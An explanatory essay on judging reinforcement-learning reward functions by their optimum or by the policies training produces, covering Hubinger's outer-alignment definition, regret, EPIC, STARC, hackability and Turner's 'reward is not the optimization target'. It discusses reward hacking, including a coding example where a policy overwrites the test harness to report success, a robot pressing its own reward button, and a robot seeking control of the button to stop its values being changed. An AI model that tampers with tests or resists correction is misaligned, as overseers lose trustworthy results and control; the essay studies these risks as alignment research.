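# Judging a reward function by the policies training produces rather than by its optimum

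## Rewards, policies and the meanings of "optimum"

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring its actions. A reward function, which may be a piece of code or a second model, gives each action a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers have used these methods to teach programs to play games and robots to walk. They now also use them to turn language models, which at first can only continue text, into assistants and programmers. Reward functions rarely capture exactly what their writers want, so nearly every one raises the question of whether it is safe to train on.

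We can judge a reward function by working out which behaviour would earn the highest possible score and asking whether anybody would want it, or by looking at the behaviour that training produces. These two methods can lead to opposite verdicts on the same reward, and comparing them is harder because "the highest possible score" has several meanings.

### The basic terms

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the usual formal setting, a Markov decision process, the system finds itself in a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) and lands in a new state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, define the value of a policy π as

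V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The sum in the brackets is the return. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the randomness in the policy's choices and in how the environment responds, so V(π) is the expected return.

The simplest version for a language model has one step. The state is the prompt x, the action is the whole output y, and a single reward r(x, y) comes at the end, so the expected return is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The policy is the network, which generates y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The initial policy is the network at the start of reinforcement learning.

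Most of this training assumes that some true reward encodes what people want but that nobody can compute it, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) spell out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Developers therefore train on a proxy, often a second network fitted to human judgements of which of two outputs is better, and hope that raising the proxy also raises the true reward. A verifiable reward, such as a set of unit tests for a program, is still a proxy, because a program can pass its tests and be wrong. An output that earns a high proxy reward and a low true reward is an exploit, and behaviour that raises the proxy through exploits is called reward hacking.

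### One step of training

Training moves the network's parameters θ, its adjustable numbers, a little way in the direction that raises the expected reward J(θ). Policy-gradient methods estimate that direction from the policy's own outputs:

∇J(θ) = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the log-probability of output y fastest. It is multiplied by the advantage, which is the reward of y minus a baseline b(x), usually the average reward on that prompt. The update therefore pushes the log-probability of y up if its reward is above the baseline and down if it is below, in proportion to the difference. The outputs are all sampled from the current policy, so an output that isn't sampled gets no direct push.

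REINFORCE is the basic form of the method. PPO adds a limit on how far one update can move the policy. RLOO and GRPO sample a group of outputs for the same prompt and compute the baseline from that group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that RLOO's advantages and those of one GRPO variant differ only by a constant factor.

Now take a policy with just two possible outputs, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and let p be the probability of A. The average reward is then also p. The network holds a score for each output, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact step for this kind of problem. Each logit changes by

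η × (probability of the output) × (its reward − the average reward)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose p = 0.1 and η = 1. The logit of A rises by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the logit of B falls by the same amount, and p goes from 0.1 to about 0.117. Now suppose p = 0.001. Output A is exactly as good as before, but its logit rises by only about 0.001, and p creeps from 0.001 to 0.001002. The better-than-average output gains in proportion to how often the policy already writes it. (Strictly, that holds for the logit, and so for the percentage growth of a small probability. The absolute gain shrinks with the square of p, which is worse.)

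A real training run can't average over every possible output, so it samples. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that an update from a single sampled output changes that output's logit by η(1 − P) times its advantage, where P is its probability. For a rare success, this change is nearly as large as possible for a given advantage, so the main difficulty is sampling the success at all. With p = 0.001 and eight outputs per prompt, A appears in about 0.8 per cent of groups. In the other groups every output scores 0, so none beats the average and the reward contributes nothing to the step.

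The algorithm affects the size of the update when a group contains a success. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, RLOO scales its step by ρ(1 − ρ) and GRPO by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the fraction of the group that succeeds. With one success in a group of eight, the factors are about 0.11 for RLOO and 0.33 for GRPO. With no successes, both are zero.

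### Four things called the optimum

In the plainest sense, the optimum is the policy with the highest expected reward when nothing restricts the choice. The unqualified phrase "reward optimum" usually means this. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that for a language model facing one prompt, this policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or spreads it over the outputs tied for the highest score. This is an odd goal for a text generator even when the reward is flawless. A model rewarded for being inoffensive could repeat one inoffensive sentence forever without losing any reward. They grant that in translation or summarising one may care only about the single best output. No training run reaches this optimum exactly, because a softmax with finite logits never gives any output a probability of 1,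 and Agarwal and colleagues note that the softmax parameters would have to go to infinity. A run can at most approach the reward optimum, and convergence theory deals with when it does.

In a narrower sense, the optimum is the best policy that the network can represent. A network's outputs share parameters, so it cannot set every probability independently. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) makes this point for policies whose logits are linear in a few features of each output. In a simple case, three outputs have logits 0, θ and 2θ, where θ is the only adjustable number, and only the middle output earns a reward, of 1. Raising θ favours the last output and lowering it favours the first. The middle output's probability is highest at θ = 0, where it is 1/3, so the best representable policy scores 1/3 even though the reward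 optimum scores 1.

Large language models are far more flexible than that, and it is hard to say how much this limit affects them. A run could end at or near the best representable policy. But expected reward need not be a concave function of the parameters, as Agarwal and colleagues show with a counterexample that holds even when the parameters can represent every policy, so following the local gradient is not guaranteed in general to reach the maximum.

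Gradient ascent tends to find a stationary point, a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero. Agarwal and colleagues call this the "folklore guarantee" for policy-gradient methods, given smooth enough functions and unbiased estimates. A stationary point is the weakest sense of "optimum", and a run can look as if it has reached one when it hasn't. Mei and colleagues give an example with three outputs worth 5, 4 and 4. If the policy writes the best output with probability 0.002 and splits the rest about evenly, its expected reward is 4.002 when 5 is available, yet the gradient's length is below 0.003. Training would eventually leave this plateau, but someone watching the reward curve could easily think the run had finished.

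The remaining sense belongs to a different objective. Language-model training often charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the initial one. The charge is β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over outputs the policy writes, of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy shifts towards outputs that the reference rarely writes. The policy that maximises expected reward minus this KL penalty has an exact formula:

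π(y | x) = (1/Z) · π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation. Add a multiplier λ to keep the sum of the probabilities at 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. That gives r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0, and solving for π(y) gives the formula. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

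This optimum depends heavily on the coefficient β. If the reference policy in the earlier example of outputs A and B writes A once in a thousand times, the KL-penalised optimum writes A about 0.7 per cent of the time at β = 0.5 and about 96 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. Doing well on one objective also doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that an algorithm with very small losses against the penalised optimum may still fall short of the best possible performance on plain reward.

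Unlike the reward optimum, the KL-penalised optimum has probabilities that correspond to finite logits, which makes it easier for training to reach. But Korbak and colleagues caution that the network may still be unable to represent it. Training also has to find it by sampling, with the same tiny steps for rare outputs.

### Two standards for judging a reward

Judging a reward by its optimum means calling it safe only if the policies that maximise it would be acceptable. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* quotes a definition of this idea from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in which a loss function (a score that training pushes down instead of up) is "outer aligned at optimum" if all the models that perform optimally on it are aligned with our goals. Under this definition, a reward fails if even one of its optimal policies is bad.

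Judging a reward by the trained policy means calling it safe if the policies that a given training process produces from it are acceptable. The best-known argument in this direction is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner tells readers to stop worrying about whether objectives are safe to maximise, because he doesn't expect training to produce a maximiser. He later limited the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he quotes the researcher Richard Ngo making a similar point, that an objective matters because samples drawn from it shape the system, so its extreme optima deserve less concern.

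A coding reward can be unsafe when judged by its optimum but very probably fine when judged by the policy that training produces. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for passing every test and up to 0.5 more for speed. Honest programs can score up to 1.2, but a program that overwrites the test harness to report immediate success on every test gets the maximum of 1.5. Suppose also that the initial policy writes this exploit once in a billion attempts, the run samples ten million programs, and nothing else the run reinforces makes the exploit more likely. The exploit then has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing at all. In the other 99 per cent of such runs, training never rewards tampering and continues to reinforce honest code.

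Changing the training setup can change the verdict on the trained policy, but not the verdict on the optimum. If the initial policy writes the exploit once in ten thousand attempts, the same ten million draws will contain about a thousand cases of it, even before training makes it more likely, and each one outscores every honest program. Judging a reward by the trained policy therefore means judging it together with the initial policy, the prompts, the algorithm and the length of the run. The assumption that nothing else makes the exploit more likely also matters, because a network's outputs share parameters, and reinforcing one kind of program also shifts the probability of others that the run never sampled.

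The KL-penalised optimum is different again. It multiplies the odds of the exploit against a 1.2-point honest program by exp(0.3/β). If those odds start at one in a billion, β = 0.1 raises them twentyfold, to two in a hundred million, and the exploit stays rare. With β = 0.01 the factor is about ten trillion, and the optimal policy writes almost nothing but the exploit. Anyone who calls a reward unsafe at its optimum therefore has to say which optimum they mean.

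Conversely, a reward may have a good optimum while a training run stalls on a plateau like the one in Mei and colleagues' example and produces a mediocre policy. Such a policy may well be unacceptable if the task is medical advice.

### Scoring highly and wanting the score

Scoring highest on a reward function is different from aiming for the highest score, though the two are easy to confuse. Hubinger's at-optimum definition concerns models that perform optimally. Another of his definitions, which Turner quotes, concerns a model that "optimizes for" the reward, which is a claim about what goes on inside the model.

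*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes being optimised from being an optimiser. People have optimised bottle caps to hold water in, but a bottle cap doesn't optimise for anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally among options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. It also describes a maze task with a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in which every door during training is red. A policy that heads for doors and a policy that heads for red things can collect the same reward in training, but they would behave differently in a maze with blue doors. Neither policy needs to represent reward.

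Turner instead defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour, as a policy that reliably picks reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. In the coding example, such a policy would overwrite the harness whenever it could, whether or not it had written a working program. But a policy without that preference could also overwrite the harness, because training had rewarded tampering and made it a habit. A policy might also be reward-seeking, in that it acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and still score badly because those beliefs are wrong.

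A reward function can be flawed even if evidence suggests that the model does not want reward, and a model can use an exploit without wanting reward. Both standards concern what policies do, so they can be applied without settling whether trained models come to pursue reward for its own sake. The answer may still matter a good deal for what a policy does in situations that training never covered.

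## The case for judging a reward by its optimum

The usual starting point is Hubinger's at-optimum definition, which *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) made more exact. It requires every model that performs optimally on the reward "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" to be intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if a policy that pursued the same objective without mistakes would do nothing we judge harmful, where the objective is inferred from the model's behaviour. A model can therefore make mistakes and still be intent aligned.

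According to a footnote in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a model in the limit does as well as possible on every data point it ever encounters, which in reinforcement learning means following the optimal policy for the environment it experiences. In the maze task where every training door is red, a policy of heading for red things stops being optimal once the model encounters a blue door, so the policy's failure there doesn't count against the reward. A reward for making paperclips does fail, because it still rewards only paperclips no matter how much data the model sees.

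A later restatement, called reward specification, requires every nearly optimal policy to be desirable, as well as every optimal one. This matters because a softmax policy approaches the optimum without reaching it, but the requirement is demanding. Suppose a disastrous output scores c less than the best output, and call a policy nearly optimal if its expected reward is within ε of the maximum. An otherwise perfect policy can then produce the disastrous output with probability ε/c and still qualify. If ε is 0.01 and the disastrous output scores 1 point less than the best, the policy can produce it once in a hundred outputs. Lowering that to one in a million with the same ε requires a penalty of 10,000 points.

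Researchers have used the at-optimum definition to sort training proposals before anyone builds them. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* describes an overview of eleven proposals, which judged imitative amplification, where a model is trained to copy a person who can consult the model, probably outer aligned. The overview judged two proposals that rely on prediction probably misaligned. Its reasoning was that a perfect predictor would start from the universal prior, a weighting over all computable explanations of its data, and that this prior is probably malign. The essay disputes the verdict on prediction. Nobody can train a perfect predictor, so no experiment can settle the disagreement.

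### Why an unreachable policy might matter

People who judge a reward by its optimum accept that no practical training run reaches it. But a new algorithm or a bigger budget doesn't change the optimum, so they can argue that a judgment based on it can still hold after those changes. This matters because objectives stay in use longer than methods. Researchers still train image classifiers, for example, but they long ago moved on from the plain convolutional networks they once used.

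In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) make a related criticism of what they call the rollout method, which is to train a policy on a reward and examine its behaviour. If the policy is bad, the reward may be wrong, or the algorithm may have failed to optimise a correct reward. A good policy can also hide errors in the reward. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent goes to A. If A is out of reach after deployment, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

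This example is also a problem for the optimum standard. Going to A is optimal under both rewards in the training environment, so the learned reward also passes if we judge it only by its optimum there. The optimum depends on the environment as well as the reward, so we can reach a lasting verdict only by considering the environments the system will meet later.

Defenders also present the standard as a worst-case test. They say that if an unlimited search for score finds nothing objectionable, a designer doesn't need to predict what a limited search will find. I think this claims too much. Suppose that in the coding example, fast, honest programs score 1.5, tampering with the tests scores 1.3 and ordinary honest programs score 1.2. The optimum is harmless, but a training run that climbs from 1.2 and stalls at 1.3 has replaced honest programs with tampering. A harmless optimum rules out a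 bad result from the strongest possible search, but not from a search that stops earlier.

The remaining reason is that a pass at the optimum stays valid as optimisers improve. A reward that is harmless with this year's methods may cause harm with next year's, because they find higher-scoring behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simulated running robot for which better optimisation found a cartwheel so effective that it broke the simulator. The weight of this reason depends on how close real optimisers come to the optimum, and experiments with stronger optimisers provide evidence about that. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner objects to the whole plan of perfecting an objective and then getting a model to pursue it, which he thinks makes the work harder.

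### Regret, and the distance between two rewards

So far a reward has either passed or failed. Regret puts a number on the failure. It is the true reward we lose by following the policy that is optimal for the proxy instead of the one that is optimal for the true reward:

regret = J_true(best policy for the true reward) − J_true(best policy for the proxy)

where J_true is the expected true return. In the original coding example, suppose the true reward equals the proxy for honest programs and is 0 for tampering. The best honest program scores 1.2 and the proxy's maximiser always tampers, so the regret is 1.2.

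Gleave and colleagues wanted to predict regret without training a policy. Their method, EPIC, measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. It first removes shaping, which is any bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a score and s′ is the state that follows s. These bonuses cancel along a path, except for a term fixed by the starting state, so they never change which policy is best. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), and multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change it.

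Their main theorem ties this distance D to the optimum standard:

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K grows if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the two optimal policies make. The regret goes to zero as D does, but the bound is very loose at ordinary distances. With even coverage of 100 states and 4 actions, K can reach 40,000, which makes the coefficient of ‖R‖ · D 64 million at γ = 0.99.

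In experiments, the distance predicted how well trained policies would perform better than the bound would suggest. In one task, a point has to get around a wall to a goal. A reward learned by regression lay 0.036 from the true reward, and one learned from preference comparisons lay 0.069 away. Policies trained on them earned −5.5 and −5.6, against −5.2 for training on the true reward. Two more rewards, learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward and a policy together, lay 0.57 and 0.78 away. Policies trained on them from scratch earned about −27 and −31. Yet the policies that had developed alongside those two rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, so anyone judging the rewards by those policies would have called them excellent.

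Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, Mirage, to defeat their own measure, EPIC. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random behaviour seldom reaches that state, and when it supplied the coverage distribution, EPIC put Mirage only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the learned rewards. Policies trained on Mirage earned about −30. When the researchers mixed random and expert behaviour, the distance rose to 0.40. So EPIC can miss an exploit that its coverage distribution rarely includes, much as a training run misses an exploit that it never samples. Wide coverage also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

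Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, extend the guarantee beyond optimal policies. STARC is a family of distances. The version that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains strips out differences that never affect how policies rank, divides each reward by its length as a vector, and halves the distance between the results. Now suppose that training moves a system from any policy π₁ to any policy π₂ that scores at least as high on the proxy. The loss of true reward obeys

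J_true(π₁) − J_true(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_true − min J_true) · d

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. If π₁ is the best policy for the true reward and π₂ the best for the proxy, the left side is ordinary regret. There is a lower bound as well: some such pair of policies always loses at least another constant times the same range times d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike.

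The formula deliberately includes the range, whereas EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward. If every policy earns between 999 and 1,000, a loss of 1 is small relative to the reward but is the most a policy can lose. Fixing the environment makes the lower bound possible. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments, because if the environment moves at random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero.

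Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the regret of optimal policies, against 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous robot-arm task, they had to estimate the distance by sampling, and the estimates ranked the rewards correctly but were inaccurate. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, had an estimated distance of 0.90, and the exact opposite of the true reward had one of 1.71 (they did not halve the distance here).

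Both measures also need the true reward or a good stand-in for it, and Gleave and colleagues say people rarely have either outside benchmarks. So for language models, the measures are mostly useful for stating precisely what conditions a proxy must meet to be safe to maximise.

### A small error with the worst possible maximiser

In chess it is easy to reward only what the player wants. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), gives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Protecting the queen earns no reward, because it matters only as a means to winning. In messier tasks, designers often reward the means as well. This may seem harmless or even helpful, since it encourages the steps a person would take.

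Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that doing so can be ruinous even in an environment with only three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state (the means), where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal state (the end), which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

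With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 999 per round trip of about 102 steps, or about 9.8 a step, which is the best available average.

Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except in the instrumental state, where it gives M/20, or 50. The round trip then yields 1,050 in proxy reward, or about 10.3 a step, while staying in the instrumental state forever yields 50 a step. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore goes to that state and stays there. Its true reward is −1 a step, the lowest any policy can get in this environment.

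A smaller error would have the same effect. With these numbers, the proxy reward for the instrumental state only has to exceed about 9.9, which is less than 1 per cent of the reward for the terminal state. When it passes that threshold, the policy that maximises the proxy changes from the best policy for the true reward to the worst. Below the threshold, the error does no harm.

Marklund and colleagues state the general result in terms of value, the total reward expected from a state onwards, relative to the long-run average. A proxy conflates reward r with value V to degree β if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals (1 − β)r + βV. In the numerical case above, β is about 0.05. They prove that for any positive lower bound on β, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy scores −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

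Learning the reward from people can produce this error in full. A person choosing between two short clips of behaviour tends to consider where each one leads, but the common fitting method assumes that only the rewards within the clip count. Marklund and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons of single steps that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. At ε = 0.01, the policy that maximises this reward then scores −1 for any M above about 1.01.

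Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and states that merely lead to them are easy to revisit. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder to reach a key, other researchers' training on a learned reward produced an agent that stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The three-state exploit is also easy to find, since an agent choosing at random would stay in the instrumental state on half of its visits. Here, judging the reward by its optimum and judging it by the policies training produces would probably lead to the same verdict. The theorem covers only the three-state example, though, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of conflation is likely too restrictive for real settings.

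### A stricter test that assumes no optimum

The modified coding example, in which a run stalls on an exploit below a harmless optimum, slips past Hubinger's definition. Skalse and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on reward hacking, close that gap. By optimising they mean any search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, wherever it stops and whatever route it takes. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

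J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot simply picks a set of rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning the other two rooms.

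Even the safer proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The same thing happens to almost every proxy once all stochastic policies are allowed. The argument is shortest for policies that can choose a plan at random at the start and stick to it. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same score. Then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise scores steadily higher on both rewards as λ rises. Any other policy π ties with the mixture on the true reward at some λ = α and on the proxy at some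 λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them beats π on one reward and loses to it on the other, which contradicts unhackability. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues consider policies whose choice of action depends only on the current state. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are those counts. Each reward divides the space into parallel flat layers of equal return. If the layers of two rewards are not parallel to each other, any region with volume contains two points that the rewards rank in opposite orders. The only unhackable proxies are therefore those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score.

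Keeping only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward doesn't prevent hackability, and neither does keeping only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still have volume. This doesn't necessarily undermine the near-optimal version of Hubinger's standard, which requires only that the policies be acceptable. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order, however slight the difference.

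However, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies in which at least two differ in their visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor scores all the policies the same. The set of all deterministic policies is one such set, as the cleaning robot example showed. A training run produces only finitely many policies, so a proxy that is hackable over all policies can be unhackable over those the run produces. The theorem doesn't help anyone pick that proxy in advance, because that requires knowing the policies and the true reward.

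Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as evidence of a problem even if optimising the proxy would never lead to that policy. For example, they say a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Nearly every proxy also fails the test, so it is little help in choosing between two of them, whereas the optimum standard can sometimes separate them. They advise developers to limit the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, to treat a learned reward as a means of producing a policy in a controlled setting, and to validate that policy before deploying it.

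## The case for judging a reward by what it reinforces

Alex Turner wrote a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, and by his own account he still believed afterwards that trained agents try to maximise reward. He now thinks this belief gets wrong what reward does. Like Skalse and colleagues, he treats a reward as a means of producing a policy. His case runs through two essays from 2022, *Reward is not the optimization target* and *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He doesn't number his steps, but they come down to three premises and a conclusion:

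1. A policy-gradient update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded actions that the policy actually took.
2. Training does not explore enough to reach the reward optimum.
3. Many different motives fit the same rewarded behaviour.
4. So we should judge a reward as a reinforcement schedule, a plan for which behaviour to strengthen and when, rather than as a statement of what is good.

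Turner also predicts that trained agents won't come to value reward above everything else. The conclusion doesn't depend on that prediction, because if a schedule did strengthen reward-seeking, we would find that out by asking what it reinforces.

### What an update strengthens

Turner gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in the brain. A process called credit assignment then picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might include the thought that seeing friends will be fun, or that the shop is nearby. Usually none of them is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger too. Turner accepts that this is one path to wireheading, taking control of the source of one's own reward.

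The policy-gradient formula is consistent with this view, since reward appears in it only as a multiplier on the parameter change that makes an output more likely. The network doesn't receive reward as an input. Turner points out that one could overwrite the reward code between updates and restore it before the next one without changing the trained network. He concludes that reward and utility are different kinds of thing. A utility function measures how good an outcome is, while the effect of a reward depends on how it compares with the policy's average reward at the time.

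Still, the better of two outputs to the same prompt always has the higher advantage, so the ranking of outcomes affects training. With enough updates and sampling, that ranking may determine where training ends up. The first premise is therefore compatible with a run that reaches the optimum, and Turner needs the second premise to rule out such a run.

Turner's first premise was originally that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned this wording in a comment on the essay. He asked how GPT-3, an early large language model, came to process the meanings of words if it began with only statistical associations between them. Turner replied that text prediction, unlike reinforcement learning, gives exact gradients towards the right output. But he also revised the essay in November 2022 to say that reward makes certain kinds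 of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and can build new computations in the process.

This change weakens the argument, because if training can build new computations, a policy that starts with no thoughts about reward may still acquire them. Turner answers that new computations track whatever explains the rewarded choices. An agent that learns to turn right when the exit is on the right, and not when a wall is there, has to compute something about the layout of the maze. It doesn't need to compute anything about the memory location that stores its reward. That seems right as long as the maze explains all the rewards, but if the grader's quirks explain some of them, the agent can gain from modelling the grader.

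Few of Turner's critics disputed the first premise. Richard Ngo, whose similar point Turner quotes, said Turner had stated it far too strongly and that fewer people had got it wrong than Turner supposed. Two researchers who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* said their paper already contained the idea. Turner answered that he kept meeting people who called the point obvious and then reasoned as if it were false, though he later granted that some earlier writers had understood it.

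Whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on who saw it first, but Ngo's complaint also affects how much earlier work the argument undermines. Turner had said that all reasoning based on the premise of reward optimisation was suspect until someone found other support for it. If researchers used "reward maximiser" as shorthand for a policy that training selected for high reward, many of their conclusions might stand without the premise. Ngo suggested that Turner look for specific disagreements before dismissing the work.

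### The trash-collecting robot

In the main thought experiment of *Reward is not the optimization target*, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Turner calls the button's effect a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant that any agent would want.

While the robot works, its network is mostly processing the room in front of it. The network may contain a rule such as "if the trash detector fires near the centre of view, reach out and grab". Each press of the button strengthens rules like this one, and after many presses the robot has a large collection of them.

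Now suppose the robot learns that the button causes the updates and considers pressing it. It can predict that doing so will make it more inclined to press the button. But training has never strengthened a rule that counts this in a plan's favour. Its existing rules count against the plan, because the robot wouldn't be picking up trash while it pressed the button. Turner concludes that a robot with enough foresight would leave the button alone, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals an agent might learn.

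His collaborator Quintin Pope says that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. Pope calls this power-seeking, as opposed to reward-seeking. The distinction is sound, but the robot's owner would still have reason to worry.

The example also depends on when the robot first presses the button. If it bumps into the button early in training, the update makes it more likely to hit the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. That is sensible where possible, but a coding model that can edit the file containing its tests has the equivalent of the button within reach from its first attempt.

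### What training never tries

Some learning methods provably reach the optimum if they keep trying every action. Turner says real systems can't do this, because an agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. His example is a learner whose algorithm forces it to cross the world for cocaine. He also points out that training routinely falls short of the maximum. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero presumably doesn't play perfect chess. Suppose AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft*, could earn an enormous bonus by performing 300 precise actions in a row. Even with a one-in-two chance of getting each action right, it would complete the sequence about once in 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts.

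Christiano agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies, but he doubted that exploration was the obstacle. Even during ordinary behaviour, what earns reward differs from what completes the task, unless developers design the reward with extraordinary care. A model that people grade can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer they will rate highest, without having to find a distant exploit.

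Small differences in reward can change a policy substantially over training if the policy constantly samples both the higher-scoring and lower-scoring outputs. Suppose a policy divides its outputs evenly between two styles, and one scores 0.05 higher because the grader favours it. Under the exact update rule with a learning rate of 1, that style rises from 50 per cent to 90 per cent of outputs in roughly 130 steps.

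Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like learning algorithms, defended the role of exploration. He imagined an agent whose first rewards all come when it completes the task, so that it comes to want the task done. Once it understands its situation, it can avoid the cases where reward and task diverge, as a person avoids addictive drugs. Christiano found this plausible only if the reward matches the task almost perfectly outside a few cases that the agent can avoid. Byrnes replied that regularisation and other pressures in training can favour a policy that scores slightly lower. So the disagreement is partly about how often the grader is wrong and by how much, which developers can measure for a given reward.

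In a similar example from Turner, an agent that has learned to want raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each, can reach a blueberry with a reward of 100 by solving a maze. It foresees that getting the blueberry would make it want blueberries, so it stays away and never has the experience that would change it. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry. He expected EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, to do that.

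Both could be right, depending on whether the agent uses predicted reward to choose actions. EfficientZero trains its estimates of a plan's value on the reward it predicts. In a pure policy-gradient method, the policy can choose an action without predicting any reward.

In September 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which don't plan with a learned model of what their actions will lead to. He had already conceded in the essay that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans explicitly for maximum reward, would seize control of its reward. He still expects to draw similar conclusions about many model-based systems, and he suspects that the important factor is how much of the computation goes into search while the system is running.

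Even with this restriction, the essay applies to most reinforcement learning on language models. But Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, and in 2025 he accepted that pretraining can give a model thoughts about reward from the start.

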